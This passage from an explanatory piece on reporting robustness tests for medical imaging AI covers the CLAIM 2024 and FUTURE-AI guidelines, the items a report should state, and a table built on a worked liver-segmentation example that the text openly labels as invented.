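The other two texts are voluntary. CLAIM 2024, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, asks authors to describe their robustness or sensitivity analysis, along with the preprocessing, the training method and any tests on external data. FUTURE-AI, a 2025 consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, includes robustness among its six principles and advises developers to identify the likely sources of variation in their data and test the model against them. A very mild robustness test can satisfy either text, so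 readers need the details of the test to judge the result.

### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs, with entries for the worked example. The details of the model and scans are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Liver segmentation, version 2.1, with the weights frozen before the test |
| Transformations and ranges | Simulated CT noise, raising a typical scan from 12 to 20 HU, the 95th percentile of local scans |
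| Training augmentations | Flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees, but no added noise |
| Order of preprocessing | Noise first, then resampling and windowing |
| Operating threshold | A pixel counts as liver if its probability is above 0.5, on original and noisy scans alike |
| Pass mark | Mean fall in Dice score below 0.03, one-sided 95% limit, set before the test |
| Clean and altered scores | 0.900 and 0.882 |
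| Fall within patients | Mean 0.018, standard deviation 0.05, upper limit 0.029 |
| Results per group | Mean fall of 0.015 in 30 women and 0.021 in 30 men |
| Number of patients | 60, with one scan and one noisy copy each |

For a classifier, the scores should include sensitivity and the false positive rate, and the report should give the number of diseased and healthy patients separately. If the system rejects images or averages predictions over several copies, the report should say so.

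The results for each group also need an upper limit. If the standard deviation is also 0.05 within each group, the upper limit is about 0.031 for women and 0.037 for men, so the model passes overall, but the test doesn't show that it passes for either sex. The FDA does not expect every group to be large enough for its own statistical test unless the developer makes a specific claim about that group. A developer who wants to claim that noise is harmless for both women and men would need to test more of each.
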